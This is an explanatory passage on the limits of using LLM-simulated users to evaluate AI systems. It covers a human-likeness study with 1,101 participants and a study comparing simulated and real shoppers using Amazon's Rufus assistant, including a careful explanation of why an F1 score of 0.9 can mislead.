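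Ibrahim and colleagues then had 1,101 people talk to one of two systems, one that behaved in a very human-like way and one that did so as little as possible. People's impressions matched what the automatic measure predicted, which is good evidence that the measure captures something people notice. It is weaker evidence about the four models, which had similar results and would be much harder for people to tell apart than these two systems. The simulated users' questions were also meant to bring out human-like behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models behave that way with real users, who may never ask such questions.

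A simulation can also agree with people about a product in general but fail to predict what any one of them will do. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to complete two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They then built a simulated copy of each person and gave it the same tasks. The copies' decisions about whether to buy had an F1 score of 0.9 against people's, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of actual purchases that were predicted. Copies that always bought something would also score 0.9 if 82 per cent of people did. Only about 2 per cent of the copies chose the same product as their human counterpart.

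The copies and the people gave similar feedback on the design of Rufus and similar ratings of the relevance and coherence of its answers. The copies reported lower satisfaction than people did, unlike the overly generous simulated users in other studies, but a stronger preference for Rufus over ordinary search. A designer could probably use such copies to find things to improve, but a retailer could not use them to predict which products Rufus would sell.
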